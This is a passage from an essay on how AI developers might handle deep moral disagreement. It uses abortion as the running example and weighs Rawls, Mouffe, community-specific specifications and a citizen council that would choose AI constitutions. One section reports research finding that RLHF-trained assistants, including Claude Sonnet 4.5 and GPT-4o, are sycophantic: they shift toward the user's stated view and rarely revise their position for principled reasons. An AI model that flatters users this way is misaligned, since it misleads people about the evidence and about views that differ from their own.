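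This is real agreement between people with opposed worldviews, reached without settling what an AI should value. The letter lists dangers from unemployment to human extinction, so each person could sign for a different reason, much as Sunstein's judges agree on a ruling. Such agreement is easier to reach on a ban than on a specification, because people who disagree about abortion can all vote against building a system without having to agree on its instructions.

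The signatories may stop agreeing if the conditions are met. A signatory who worries only about losing control might then accept superintelligence, while one who thinks no machine should ever surpass human beings would want the ban to continue. The letter is also about future systems and describes the benefits of AI tools, so a developer cannot tell from a signature whether the person would help write a specification for today's assistants.

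### Rejecting pluralism, and the dispute between Rawls and Mouffe

Some groups reject the aim of accommodating several worldviews. In his *Syllabus of Errors* of 1864, Pope Pius IX condemned the view that Catholicism should no longer be the only religion of the state. The Second Vatican Council accepted a right to religious freedom in 1965, but a minority of Catholics, known as integralists, still argue that the state should help the church guide people towards their spiritual good. An integralist has no reason to want an AI specification that treats Catholicism as one perspective among many.

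Rawls addressed such groups in *Political Liberalism* (1993). He called people reasonable if they are willing to propose fair terms of cooperation and keep to them when others do, and if they accept that conscientious people can reach different conclusions about how to live. An overlapping consensus has to include reasonable doctrines but can leave out unreasonable ones. People who hold unreasonable doctrines keep their rights as citizens, but nobody has to change the principles to win them over, and society may have to contain any of their doctrines that threaten its just institutions.

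The abortion debate shows how hard it is to draw this line. In a footnote to the same book, Rawls wrote that any reasonable balance of political values would give women a qualified right to abortion in the first three months of pregnancy, and that a doctrine denying this was to that extent unreasonable. Critics objected that he had ruled out one side of an ongoing dispute by definition. He later explained that the footnote expressed his opinion, not an argument, and that Catholics could keep arguing against the right in terms other citizens could assess.

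The political theorist Chantal Mouffe rejects the way Rawls separates reasonable from unreasonable doctrines. In *Deliberative Democracy or Agonistic Pluralism?* (1999) and later work, she argues that this separation is a political decision, and that calling it a requirement of morality or reason hides the power behind it. She believes every consensus excludes someone. She wants opponents to keep their conflict in the open and treat one another as adversaries with a right to fight for their views.

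*Justice After Identity* reports two similar criticisms of Rawls. Iris Marion Young argues that an ideal of impartiality can let a dominant group present its own standpoint as universal, and Charles Mills argues that the actual social contract has often organised racial domination. The paper makes a similar point about AI, arguing that a model that consistently appeals to rights, inclusion and tolerance may be expressing one defensible moral outlook, and that calling the model unbiased turns that outlook into the standard for judging all others.

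Mouffe's criticism is convincing as a description of what developers do when they decide which groups to consult. But she also excludes some groups. Her adversaries must share a commitment to liberty and equality, even if they interpret these ideals differently, so an integralist might fail her test as well as Rawls's. Her approach differs from his mainly in how it treats those who are excluded. A developer who follows Mouffe would publish which positions it excluded and why, let those groups challenge the decision, and stop describing the agreement among the remaining groups as everyone's. The history of Catholic teaching on religious freedom supports this openness, since a church that Rawls would once have called unreasonable changed its position for its own religious reasons, although the change took a century, which is longer than a developer can wait to release a model.

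### Assistants that surface disagreement

Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, apply a similar idea to individual conversations. Assistants trained by RLHF tend to be sycophantic, telling users what they already believe. Suppose an assistant agrees with every user who opposes abortion and every user who supports access to it. A developer who studied its answers in bulk would find them pluralistic, because they represent both groups in exact proportion, even though each user heard only her own opinion.

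They propose three habits for an assistant:

- Scoping: it marks any contested view, including its own, as partial.
- Signalling: it points out when the user's view conflicts with other reasonable views or with the evidence.
- Repair: it changes its position when it hears a new argument or new evidence, and not because the user is annoyed.

Repair is the hardest to train because it depends on what happened between one answer and the next. A displeased user will probably prefer an answer that gives in, so her rating trains the reward model to reward giving in.

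In a small test on contested moral questions (198 samples for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 100 for GPT-4o), both models moved towards the user's view and scored poorly on repair. Vishwarupe and colleagues offer this as an illustration, and newer models may behave differently. They also ask who decides which reasons are "principled". If an assistant changes its advice after a user quotes scripture, judges will disagree about whether it responded to a reason or gave in.

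These habits would help two groups that accept each other as adversaries, but they could make things worse for people who refuse to hear both sides, because signalling presents them with the view they find offensive. Someone who is pregnant and frightened may also want help more than a reminder that others disagree with her. A developer could have the assistant mention the disagreement once, briefly, and then respect her choice about whether to discuss it.

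### Replies that keep a single specification

The simplest way to handle a refusal is to record it as an answer, as economists can do with protest answers. Suppose a developer invites 200 opponents of abortion to review a specification. Sixty decline, and 112 of the remaining 140 accept the text. The developer could announce 80% acceptance by leaving out the people who declined. Among all 200, acceptance would be 56% if everyone who declined would have rejected the text, and 86% if they all would have accepted it. An honest report would give this range, along with the reasons people gave for declining.

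Sloane and colleagues suggest a public database of failures in participatory design, which would include deliberate absences and explain why some people refuse to "get counted". These people may not want to appear in a developer's statistics either, so the developer should report how many declined without guessing at their beliefs. Recording refusals is only for show if the developer would release the agent however many people refused. The developer could promise to withhold the agent from a task when more than half of either group's invitees refuse to take part, but a well-organised group could then block the task by boycotting the process.

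Another reply is to settle for a modus vivendi. In *Societal and technological progress*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) think that this is how diverse societies usually work. The researchers, who work at Google DeepMind but wrote in a personal capacity, object to what they call the Axiom of Rational Convergence, the assumption that rational people would eventually agree on one ethics given enough time, information and freedom from bias. Their main example of a proposal that relies on it is coherent extrapolated volition. They compare the axiom to Euclid's parallel postulate, which mathematicians can replace to get a different but consistent geometry. They argue that AI safety can likewise start from the assumption that disagreement is permanent.

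They point out that many disagreements have persisted despite education, information and time. This doesn't refute the axiom, because nobody has ever deliberated under ideal conditions. Their practical argument is stronger. A developer has to release a model among people who disagree now, and needs a plan that works whether or not those people would eventually agree.

Leibo and colleagues argue that courts, legislatures and habits of compromise hold a society together even when its members share few values. People obey a rule because they think the process was legitimate, the state forces them to, it suits their interests or they are used to it. Rawls would call much of this a modus vivendi and ask what happens when one side becomes dominant. Leibo and colleagues would prevent that by dividing power among many institutions. This is a reasonable answer for a country with independent courts,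 but it fits AI less well because only a few companies train the most capable models.

A stable arrangement can also be unjust. One of their examples of coercion is the federal government's enforcement of school desegregation in the United States. Segregation had been a settled local arrangement, and the people who ended it were right to disturb the peace. Both sides of the abortion dispute compare themselves to people who refused to tolerate an established injustice, so both will think that advice to coexist misses the point.

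A developer could instead limit the objective to matters that both sides leave open. For example, the agent would give medical information but do nothing about bookings. Like a system of vetoes, this fails if either group believes the agent must act. People who refuse to hear both sides may object even to the medical information, and each new group the developer consults can remove more from the objective. Leibo and colleagues observe that a developer who doesn't know where a model will be used has to make it bland enough for the least forgiving setting, and that such a model fails people who need empathy or precise advice. A group with nothing to gain from any agreement also won't bargain. In Nash's formula, if a group values having no agent at 1, the maximum, no policy can leave it better off.

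### A specification for each community

If one specification can't satisfy everyone, a developer could write several. Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three ways an AI model can be pluralistic. Suppose 60% of a population thinks abortion is permissible and 40% thinks it is wrong.

| Kind of pluralism | What the model does when someone asks whether abortion is wrong | What somebody has to decide first |
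|---|---|---|
| Overton | Presents all the reasonable answers | Which answers are reasonable |
| Steerable | Answers faithfully from a perspective that a user or community has chosen | Which perspectives it may adopt |
| Distributional | Says that it is permissible 60% of the time and wrong 40% of the time | Which population to match |

Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if "significant swaths of the population" would agree with it. A belief held by 2% of people might not qualify, however central it is to their lives. They also allow the developer to add restrictions, for example on safety. The developer therefore has to take a position on the dispute between Rawls and Mouffe when designing the system.

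Distributional pluralism is useful for simulating a survey, but an answer drawn at random from a population's views is poor moral advice. Standard alignment training also seems to reduce distributional pluralism. Sorensen and colleagues measured the distance between models' and people's answers to survey questions, where 0 means the two sets of answers have the same distribution. For Google's Gemma model, alignment training increased the distance from 0.36 to 0.52 for Americans' answers and from 0.33 to 0.51 for Japanese answers. GPT-3 changed much less. These models are old, but the result is a reason to doubt that standard alignment training preserves a population's range of views.

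Separate specifications depend on steerable pluralism. A Catholic school could use an assistant that gives advice in line with church teaching, while a family-planning charity uses one that helps its clients book appointments. Each group could endorse its own objective instead of only accepting a shared one as fair, and both could use the same underlying model. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* describes an earlier system, Modular Pluralism, that combined a general language model with smaller models trained for particular communities. Another model then merged their outputs into one summary. A developer who wanted separate assistants would leave out the merging step.

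The school also needs to know that the model is following its teaching and hasn't merely learned to produce similar answers. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) compared models' decisions with the policies of the organisations they were meant to serve. In one domain, models reached similar accuracy even though they differed greatly in how well they followed an organisation's process. The school's assistant, for example, might decline to recommend abortion because of perceived medical risk rather than the school's teaching. The school would notice the difference only when a pupil asked about a procedure with very little risk.

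Sorensen and colleagues warn that a broad label, such as a nationality or a religion, can also reduce the people it covers to a stereotype. An assistant steered to be "Catholic" might repeat official doctrine to parishioners who disagree with some of it, or imitate what non-Catholics on the internet think Catholics believe. Members of the community could check for this with an ideological Turing test.

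Leibo and colleagues propose four principles for systems of this kind. Models should have rich information about their setting. Communities should be able to shape the norms of the systems they use, within broader social constraints. The systems should keep learning from approval and disapproval. Authority over them should be divided among users, app developers, platforms and regulators. In the simplest example they give, a comedy-writing assistant may risk a mildly offensive joke that would be unacceptable from a technical support assistant.

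That example is easy because nobody thinks comedy and technical support should follow the same rules, whereas people with opposed worldviews often claim that their own view is right for everyone. Leibo and colleagues also treat standards of evidence as cultural norms that vary between groups, and they largely give up the distinction between fact and opinion. This is risky for a developer, because a community could ask for an assistant that tells its members false things about the medical effects of abortion, and justify the request by its own standards of evidence. The constraints Leibo and colleagues allow could forbid this, but somebody would have to argue that those constraints are not just the preference of one culture.

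### A council that chooses three constitutions

Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, outlines a public institution that would choose several specifications. After a three-month briefing on AI, a council of 100 randomly selected Americans would serve for two years and select three constitutions from proposals by AI companies, research organisations and members of the public who had gathered at least 100,000 electronic signatures. Companies would have to train a model on one of the three to qualify for federal contracts. They would be free to decline, and to sell other models to everyone else.

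The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, would check the proposals for missing components and undue risks and evaluate the models trained on them, but it would not choose the constitutions. If AI capabilities changed, the Center could recall the council and suggest amendments. Each new council could keep, amend or replace what it inherited.

This goes further than consultation because citizens would make a decision that affects a company's income. It also allows more than one acceptable answer. How well it served opposed groups would depend on the voting rule. Suppose 60 members support abortion access and 40 oppose it. If the council chose each constitution by a separate majority vote, the 60 could choose all three. If each member had one vote and the three proposals with the most votes won, the 40 could secure one by voting together, because the other 60 could not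 give three rivals more than 40 votes each. A group of ten could not secure one this way.

Small groups might have no members on the council. In a simple random draw, a community that makes up 2% of the population would have a 13% chance of getting none of the 100 seats. It might also struggle to collect 100,000 signatures.

A constitution could be chosen as one of the three and still go unused, because Frazier's proposal lets each company choose which one to adopt, and all of them could pick the same one. People dealing with a government agency would get whichever model the agency had bought. Experts from government and industry would compile the council's briefing materials, which would give people who already distrust those institutions a reason to distrust the result. Even so, the council would partly answer the objection to private authority, since a company could no longer choose the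 rules for government AI on its own.

### What separation cannot settle

Separate specifications work best when one community's assistant has little effect on anyone else. An agent that books abortions doesn't meet that condition. Leibo and colleagues recognise that groups often apply their norms to outsiders. They mention a religious baker who refuses to make a cake for a same-sex wedding, environmental groups that lobby for laws binding on everyone, and Indigenous communities that want developers to respect their system of land ownership. Leibo and colleagues leave such conflicts to courts, legislatures and negotiation.

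AI agents would produce many more conflicts between groups. Suppose a patient's agent, which follows a specification that supports access to abortion, asks a Catholic hospital's agent to arrange one. Each agent follows its own community's values, but the hospital either schedules the appointment or doesn't. The hospital's agent could refuse or refer the patient to another hospital, though some Catholics would regard a referral as complicity. Someone has to write a rule for these encounters, and the groups will disagree about it for the same reasons they disagreed about a single specification.

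Communities also contain dissenters. A pregnant sixteen-year-old at a religious school may need information that the school's assistant withholds. Letting the school choose the specification binds her to a view she may not share, but letting her choose her own means the school no longer has the assistant it asked for. A developer could require every assistant to tell users when it is following a community's rules and that other assistants exist. Ordinary honesty seems to require this modest protection, but a community that considers leaving the faith a disaster would not see it as neutral.
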